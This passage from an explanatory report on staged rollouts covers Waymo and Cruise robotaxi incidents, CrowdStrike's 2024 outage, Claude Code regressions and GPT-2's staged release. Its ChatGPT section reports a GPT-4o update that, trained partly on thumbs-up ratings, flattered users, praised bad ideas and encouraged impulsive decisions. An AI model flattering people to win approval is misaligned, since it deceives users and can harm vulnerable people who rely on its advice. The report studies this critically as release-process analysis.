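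Thirteen cars entered construction zones, but on only three days. The incidents came in groups because every car ran the same software and met the same closure. The usual formulas are for independent events, so they are a poor model for correlated failures like these. An estimate of how often the problem arises is better based on the number of days than the number of cars.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, four days before it finished updating its cars. Because it had halted freeway operations while it worked on the problem, its driverless service could not build up a freeway record with the new version before the restart, and confidence in the correction had to come from other kinds of testing. Such a restart is effectively a new first stage, which calls for few cars and close monitoring regardless of the previous version's record.

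The November recall covers eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to get past police officers who were slowing the traffic behind them, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The software may have had a different fault this time, but the danger to a worker behind the cones was the same as in May.

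On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. Waymo therefore cannot show that it has solved the problem by testing driverless cars on California freeways, and will need to use safety drivers, simulation or closed tracks. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company corrects the faults. The order applied only in California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide.

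Two recalls followed on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and the cars were barred from freeways until it was ready. The other recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software to fix that fault on 6 November.

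The DMV's order removed only the function that had failed and let Waymo keep operating on city streets, where its crash record is strong. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV had suspended all the driverless permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise. A narrow restriction disrupts passengers and the company less, which makes it easier for a regulator to act before anyone is hurt. But it is possible only when the regulator can separate the fault from the rest of the service. Cars can be kept off freeways with a map, but school buses stop on ordinary streets, so the nearest equivalent would be to take the cars off the road at the start and end of each school day.

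## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: an expansion that was reversed

Cruise, a company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), moved through California's permit stages faster than Waymo. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo could. On 10 August 2023, the state let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. On 24 October, the state suspended its driverless permits, and Cruise never ran a driverless service there again.

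### The vote of 10 August

Until the vote, Cruise could sell driverless rides only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and in part of the city. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) removed both limits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), the commissioners passed it by 3 votes to 1, and Waymo and Cruise could already give free driverless rides at all hours. But the vote gave Cruise a reason to run many more driverless cars.

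San Francisco had objected for months. Between late May and the end of 2022, 911 callers reported 92 driverless cars that had stopped unexpectedly in traffic, most of them Cruise's. The city asked the CPUC to keep paid service out of downtown and rush hour, to let the fleet grow only in fixed increments, and to make new data on the cars' readiness public for 30 days before each expansion. Mission Local (2023) reported that by August 2023 the fire department had logged about 55 cases of driverless cars getting in its way, most of them since April. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* reports that robotaxis twice blocked firehouse driveways, so another firehouse had to send the ambulance, and that one forced a fire engine to back up and find another route to a burning building.

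CPUC staff ruled that the city's objections were not valid grounds for a protest, because the rules forbid protests that reopen an earlier decision or rely purely on policy arguments. Cruise argued that the DMV was responsible for overseeing how its cars drove, and the city for handling traffic violations. The CPUC mainly checked whether Cruise had a complete and reasonable plan for protecting its passengers, so the commissioners learned little from this review about the risk to people outside the car. In the CPUC's announcement (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, said that regulators did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

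On 16 August the city asked the CPUC to pause the expansion. The San Francisco City Attorney complained in *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023) that the expansion had no limit on fleet size. The next day a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the car's passenger was hurt. The DMV then had Cruise halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

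### Struck, then dragged

Cruise commissioned two outside reviews of what happened on 2 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports the following January, with much of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and disputed some of their conclusions.

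At 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with no passengers and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. A woman crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan, whose driver fled, hit her at about 22 miles per hour, carried her forward and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had, and one of its front wheels ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove another 20 feet with her underneath.

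Cruise's software tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan struck her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it considered only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path. As she tumbled, it kept losing track of her. It braked for an unidentified object in the road a quarter of a second before the car hit her.

After a collision, the software either made an emergency stop, keeping the car in place, or pulled over to clear the lane. A frontal impact with a person should have led to an emergency stop. The software inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked the object. The car's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg to one side, so the software recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre should end, but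 its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a better place. One of its cameras showed her legs the whole time. The car stopped because one wheel had turned differently from the others and the software treated this as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replied that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, and that it had earlier sped up while she was still walking across in front of it. Whether a human would have hit her is a closer question than either side suggests. Exponent's report puts the usual response time to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. A driver who braked firmly two seconds after the Nissan's impact would have stopped about three metres short of her, while one who took two and a half seconds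 would have hit her at a much lower speed. Exponent agrees that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on and dragged her.

Earlier stages had not exposed this fault because the software had never had to handle a pedestrian under the car. Cruise counted more than five million miles before the crash without injuring a pedestrian. Driving with a safety driver could not have exposed the fault either, because the driver would have taken over. A closed-track test with a mannequin might have exposed it, but some Cruise employees regarded tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical".

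Koopman suspects that the complaints about stranded cars made matters worse by encouraging Cruise to design cars that cleared the lane quickly. A remote assistant connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company began briefing officials that day.

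| Recipient | What Cruise showed or said on 3 October | When the recipient first had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that cut out and that the presenter paused at the impact; no mention of the dragging | That afternoon |
| DMV | A video with connection problems; the two sides disagree about which version; no mention of the dragging | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call with no mention of the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October |
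| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, several times; Cruise confirmed the dragging when officials asked | At the meeting |
| Journalists | A clip ending around the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | Cruise did not show it to them |

Cruise's staff had planned to play the video and wait for questions. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting record a company lawyer calling the dragging the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it at the meeting. Cruise's first two written reports also left it out. NHTSA's form asked for details from before, during and after the crash, but the first report, filed that afternoon, covered nothing after the impact. In the second, a week later, Cruise said it had nothing to add. A paralegal had prepared both with little supervision. Cruise mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward only in its third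 report, in November, after GM pressed it to do so.

The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet, so Cruise, which wanted the expansion, was deciding how prominently to mention the best argument against it, the dragging. The dragging revealed a defect in every Cruise car. An account that omitted it would describe only a robotaxi that braked for a woman whom a human driver had thrown into its path, which was perhaps a point in the robotaxi's favour. A crash count would have recorded one collision with or without the dragging.

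Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked that day whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. The DMV could have overruled them, but it did not know there was a decision to make. The cars kept driving for three more weeks with a fault that Cruise knew about.

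The DMV eventually learned of the dragging from another government agency. Its 24 October order cited both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise stopped driverless service in its other cities within days, and on 2 November it recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept the car still. Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

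Quinn Emanuel's lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. That finding deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, criticised the heavy redactions in Exponent's report. It also criticised the talk of restoring trust, because people can trust a company that doesn't deserve it.

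In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, after first offering the CPUC $75,000. The pedestrian received more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The official penalties totalled about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a programme on which GM had spent more than $10 billion, and losing the permits cost far more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the programme.

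### Whether the staging worked

The limited deployment arguably worked. When the crash happened, Cruise had at most 150 driverless cars on the city's streets. One pedestrian was seriously hurt, and within a month the company had withdrawn its driverless service everywhere. If the same software had been running in tens of thousands of cars, more people might have been dragged before anyone corrected it.

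The low injury count is weak evidence, because one injured pedestrian in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one per million miles and one per 100 million. Cruise had also expanded very fast. It passed its first million driverless miles in February 2023 and drove the remaining four-fifths or so of its total in less than eight months. The fire department's complaints accumulated over much the same period.

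The warnings before August concerned problems such as blocked fire engines, which would not have led engineers to the post-collision fault. But the slower growth the city wanted reduces exposure to every fault, including unknown ones. Koopman goes further, arguing that the same warnings showed Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, and a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact.

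The withdrawal was quick only once the DMV had the facts, which it got partly by luck. Some of Cruise's executives had worried about showing the video to the city's transport agency, which they saw as an adversary likely to leak it. If they had withheld it, the DMV might have gone on considering the larger fleet. The cap on the fleet limited the damage, but the checks on expansion were poor. The CPUC had set aside the city's evidence in August, and the DMV lacked the most important fact for much of October. A rule requiring the full recording of every injury crash to go straight to the regulator, before any briefing, would have removed Cruise's choice about what to emphasise.

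### Federal reporting since 2025, and Tesla's robotaxis

Federal rules have since moved towards fewer reports. Under NHTSA's order on automated cars, Cruise had to report a serious crash within a day. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 extended the deadline to five days (Mayer Brown, 2025). According to a 2026 NHTSA notice, companies also report less severe crashes monthly and no longer file updates at fixed intervals when they have no new information. The less severe crashes are also subject to a damage threshold, which the Automotive Service Association puts at $1,000.

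Allowing five days might make first reports more accurate, but Cruise had enough time, since it knew about the dragging within seven hours. The end of scheduled updates may matter more, because Cruise added the dragging to its crash report only in the second scheduled update. The order also covers only crashes, so companies do not have to file a federal report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching it. Consumer Reports objected that the amendment did little about companies that underreport. In 2026 NHTSA was seeking to extend and modify the programme, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* urged the agency to keep reporting mandatory.

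Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin six days after the amendment took effect. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) described about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. This was a more cautious first stage than anything Cruise was doing by 2023. Outsiders could learn little from it, however, because in 2025 Tesla had the written descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA removed from the public files as confidential business information.

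A later report with a public description illustrates what such redactions hide. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* covers a September 2026 incident in Dallas, officially classified as a collision with a fixed object. According to the description, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care. Without this description, readers could not tell the incident from a car hitting a wall. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redaction remains a problem in records of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which are separate from its robotaxis.

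The reports also show that people sometimes operate the robotaxis remotely. Walford (2026) noted in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had classed one of four newly reported crashes as a remote-operator collision. By late November, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, had counted five cases involving remote operators and calculated that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles driven. The federal data do not include crashes that remote operators or front-seat observers prevent.

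The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. NHTSA's order does not require Tesla to report mileage, so this count does not give a crash rate.

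## Software updates that reached everyone: CrowdStrike in 2024 and ChatGPT in 2025

A robotaxi company has to build or buy cars before it can expand, which slows it down whether or not it is careful, but a software company can send a new version to every customer within an hour. Many software companies therefore use a staged rollout, sending a change to a small share of machines or users first, and then to more if measurements stay acceptable. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file without this step and disabled millions of computers. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small group of users first. The results looked good, but the updated model was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days of release.

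### How a staged rollout works

Engineers call the first group to receive an update a canary, after the birds miners once used to detect dangerous gas. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a company needs a way to deploy a change to only part of a service, a way to evaluate whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that takes the result into account.

Suppose a company wants to update a photo app with ten million users. It picks 100,000 of them at random, gives them the new version and keeps a comparison group on the old one. For a day it compares how often the app crashes in each group, how fast it runs and how many people complain. The comparison group helps the company separate the update's effects from those of outside events, such as a phone network failure, which would cause more errors in both groups. The company sets a threshold for each measurement before the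 trial starts. If the new version crosses one, the release software stops the rollout and reinstalls the old version without waiting for a manager. Otherwise the update goes to a larger group, and the company repeats the comparison.

What this can detect depends on the size of the first group. Suppose the new version crashes for one user in 10,000. The chance that it crashes for at least one person in a group of n users is

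1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 9.5% for a group of 1,000 and 99.995% for a group of 100,000. The smaller group will probably miss the fault altogether.

Even in the larger group, the company may not notice it. Suppose that one user in 1,000 has a crash on an ordinary day for other reasons. Among 100,000 users, the company expects 100 ordinary crashes, and the fault adds about ten. But the number of ordinary crashes also varies from day to day, typically by about its square root, which here is ten. If the company stops the rollout only when the count is more than twice that variation above normal, the alarm needs more than 120 crashes, and the fault usually produces too few:

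| Size of first group | Expected number of people with the new fault | Chance of at least one | Chance that the alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 86% |

A lower threshold would catch more faults but also stop more good releases. At the threshold in the table, a harmless update has about a 2% chance of setting off the alarm on any one measurement, so a team that watches 20 independent measurements would stop about a third of its harmless updates. A more specific measurement helps more than a lower threshold. If the fault produces an error message that the old version never produced, a single case reveals it, and the third column of the table applies instead of the fourth.

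Faults that affect nearly every machine are much easier to find. If an update crashes half the machines that receive it, the chance that none of ten machines crashes is about one in a thousand. The file CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 had this kind of fault, so a trial on a handful of office computers would very probably have exposed it.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that runs on each customer's computer and looks for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer instead of a single program. CrowdStrike occasionally releases new code for the sensor, and much more often sends out small content files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for.

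CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor in stages, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024): first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not stage content files. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day and sent each to all customers in one session. A customer that kept its sensors two versions behind therefore still received new content at the same time as everyone else.

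The fault had been present since February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early content files all accepted any value in the 21st field, so the code never read it. The company's 12 automated test cases also accepted any value in that field. Four content updates for the feature between 5 March and 24 April worked as expected.

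On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of detection rules for the feature, and one required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program approved it because that program was also designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which made it read memory outside the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's preliminary review cites the success of earlier updates as one reason for releasing this one. But that success was no evidence that this update would work, because the new file made the unchanged code do something it had never done before.

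CrowdStrike had some reason to treat content differently. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a company that held back each update for several days would leave its customers open to attacks it already knew how to detect. Meyers told the hearing that customers who choose to wait for new content still take this risk. But the file of 19 July was meant to collect data on possible new methods of attack, so delaying it by a few hours would probably have done little harm. The company also regarded content as configuration data instead of code, but that distinction is a poor guide to risk because a computer's behaviour depends on both. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, uses the outage to illustrate that data is as important as code and less often validated.

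At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that another security company, Symantec, crashed its customers' Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007 and then began releasing updates incrementally. Meyers said he did not believe that treating content as code was standard in the industry, even in 2024.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The new version protected computers that came online afterwards, but computers that had already crashed still had the bad file on their disks. Many of them crashed again before they could download the replacement, because the sensor loads early in Windows startup to catch malicious programs that also start early. CrowdStrike advised customers to connect these computers by cable and restart them, since a wired connection comes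 up faster than Wi-Fi and might give them time to fetch the new file. If that failed, somebody had to repair each machine by hand, and an encrypted disk could require a recovery key.

CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July. By 24 July the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%. The company had stopped distributing the update in little more than an hour, but repairing the damage took ten days. A rollback plan has to cover the machines that already have the fault, and it should work even if those machines cannot start.

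Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. These included computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Many of the computers failed at the same time because they had the same fault and received the same file. Shaw cites an estimate of more than $5 billion in damage.

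CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests that use a specific value in every field. These changes prevent this fault and others like it. Staged deployment, the last of the six findings in the root-cause analysis, is the one that limits the damage from faults nobody has thought of. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If it had started with its own machines, customers' machines might not have crashed at all.

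New content now goes to CrowdStrike's own machines first and then to customers who volunteered as early adopters. Other customers receive it later, and can choose to wait longer or refuse it. Adam Meyers told Congress that the company watches for problems at each step and can withdraw an update before it reaches more people (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). The monitoring has to count machines that have stopped reporting, because a computer that crashes while starting may be unable to report an error.

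Microsoft now requires the security companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) also describes a tool for sending repairs to computers that cannot start, and a plan to let security programs run outside the kernel, where a similar error would be less likely to crash the whole computer.

Other companies still had the same gap. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two large outages within three weeks in late 2025. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and that the second affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Before the second outage, engineers were gradually rolling out protection against a serious security flaw when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle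 the change. Switching the tool off seemed trivial, and they did it through a separate configuration system that, Cloudflare explained, does not make changes gradually.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had extended gradual release and automatic rollback to most of its configuration changes. In one of its main systems, customers on the free plan now receive changes first. This protects the most critical services but puts more of the risk on free users. The first stage could also still miss a fault that depends on how large businesses use the system.

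### ChatGPT, April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, went through all the stages the company had. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the training system scores the answers using several reward signals, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

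The new model praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions without involving users. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that users preferred the new model's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

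Experienced staff also tried the model by hand, and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that these testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI released the model because users seemed to like it, despite its testers' unease. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

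The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. This was much easier than CrowdStrike's repair because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so users did not have to do anything. However, OpenAI could not withdraw the advice the model had already given. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

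### Measuring the wrong thing

Almost any trial, even a small one with crude measurements, would have stopped CrowdStrike's file. But OpenAI didn't need a larger A/B test to encounter sycophancy, which was common enough for ordinary users to notice within days. Testing on ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked being flattered.

The test was also too similar to the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures for deciding whether to release it. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. The Pentagon's rule that developers must never see the test data guards against a similar problem, but it would not have helped here, because new users in new conversations still rewarded the same behaviour.

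Daily return is also an ambiguous measurement. It rises whether people come back to a chatbot because it solves their problems or because it tells them they are brilliant. To tell these apart, OpenAI needed a measurement that would get worse as flattery increased. For example, it could have shown the model the same weak business plan many times, half the time as the user's own and half the time as a competitor's, and compared the verdicts. OpenAI was researching related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, the competitor that makes the Claude models, had developed one in 2022.

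A comparison group can also miss faults that both versions share, because it shows only whether the new version is worse than the old. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of the last couple of updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If each update is only slightly more flattering than the one before, every comparison can look acceptable while the model gets steadily worse. A fixed standard, such as a maximum rate of agreement with false statements, would reveal this.

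Some of the possible harms are also too rare for a small trial to detect. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean that ChatGPT caused them. If an update made such signs a tenth more common, the expected number in a trial of 100,000 users would rise from 70 to 77, which is within the ordinary variation of about eight. To detect the rise, OpenAI would need a far larger trial and would have to search conversations for signs of distress, which it was not yet doing in spring 2025.

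### Changes to launch decisions

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, reliability and tendency to deceive, could now block a release, as safety problems already could. It said it would block a release on testers' judgement even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, an "alpha" stage for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. The bias in a volunteer sample could be useful here, since the people most willing to write detailed complaints were the ones who exposed the April model. But volunteers are less likely to reveal how a model affects somebody who is lonely or unwell and sees nothing wrong with its answers.

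The most important of these promises is to give testers' judgement more weight, because the April test had produced a warning that the company decided not to act on. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI did not specify how many worried testers would stop a release. The company also still had commercial reasons to prefer usage figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

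Anthropic had a related problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced weeks of complaints to three separate changes:

| Date introduced | Change | Effect | Date reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | Users found the assistant less intelligent | 7 April |
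| 26 March | Removal of old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | A bug removed it again at every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Worse programming | 20 April |

Anthropic had tested all three changes, but the bug in the second got through code reviews, automated tests and use by its own staff. Many employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. Releasing an update to employees first provides weak evidence when they do not use the product that customers will receive.

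The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect only afterwards, when it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. With the first change, Anthropic had correctly predicted from its tests that the model would be slightly less intelligent and users would wait much less, but it misjudged whether they would prefer intelligence or speed.

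The changes were also hard to tell apart because they reached different groups of users at different times. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish this from the normal variation in complaints. OpenAI missed the combined effect of its changes because it had tested each one separately before releasing them together. Anthropic released its changes separately, but so close together that it could not easily see which one was responsible. To avoid both problems, a company has to test the whole combination before release and leave enough time between releases to see the effect of each.

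Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. Changes that might make the assistant less capable will also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", a fixed time in limited use before wider release. Smaller effects require a longer period to detect. If an assistant normally completes 70% of its tasks and a change lowers this to 67%, a trial needs roughly 3,800 tasks with the change and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular assistant handles that many tasks quickly, but users seldom report whether the code worked.

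## GPT-2 and the release of model weights in steps

OpenAI could roll back its flattering version of ChatGPT, but in 2019 it faced a harder decision over publishing the weights of GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, copy it or train it further, and the developer cannot recall it. A model published this way has open weights. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest.

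### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. The company therefore released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but gave no schedule for releasing the other versions.

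In May 2019, OpenAI began calling its gradual release of GPT-2 a "staged release". It said the purpose was to give people time to study the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate each release before the next.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, and a simple detector of GPT-2's writing |
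| August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

(OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The purpose of the intervals changed. The first was mainly for discussion. By May, OpenAI believed that many others could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. It set aside the summer for research on bias, detection and misuse. In August, it planned to spend a few more months awaiting results from outside partners and watching how people used the 774-million-parameter version, and said that either could change its plans. By November, other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI still completed its schedule to give the field an example of a full staged release.

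### What OpenAI and its partners learned

OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says that partners could use the model only for approved research and had to report every four weeks. They also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

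Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's writing. In an early test, a person picked out the better samples, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain then tested the three larger sizes without human selection. For each size, they showed 200 people stories that a program had cleaned up, and calculated a credibility score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

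The gap between the top two models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited this as a reason to release the full model. But every story continued the first sentence of the same article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, so the results are weak evidence about fake reviews or impersonation. The average also matters less to a propagandist who can discard bad stories. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the full model's stories top marks for clarity, accuracy and believability, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. That difference could be due to chance, but Solaiman and colleagues also thought the full model's advantage was mainly in its best outputs.

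Detectors became less accurate as the models grew. When the models chose their words without restrictions, OpenAI's simple detector correctly classified 88% of samples for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A better detector reached about 95% for the full model by November, but OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9%. On a website that receives a million posts a day, 1% of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post would catch 9,500 machine posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six of its flags would be wrong, compared with about one in eleven at 99.9% accuracy.

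Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on text from a small version of GPT-2 did worse on text from a large version, while detectors trained on large versions worked well on small ones. A detector trained on text from each publicly released version would therefore have been weak against the next. The sample text that OpenAI published in May largely solved this problem, because outsiders could train detectors on the full model's output six months before anyone could download the model.

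Samples could not show what people might do by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on their own material. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and found that it produced ideologically consistent propaganda, most of which an existing detector missed. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning, and the University of Oregon developed tests for bias.

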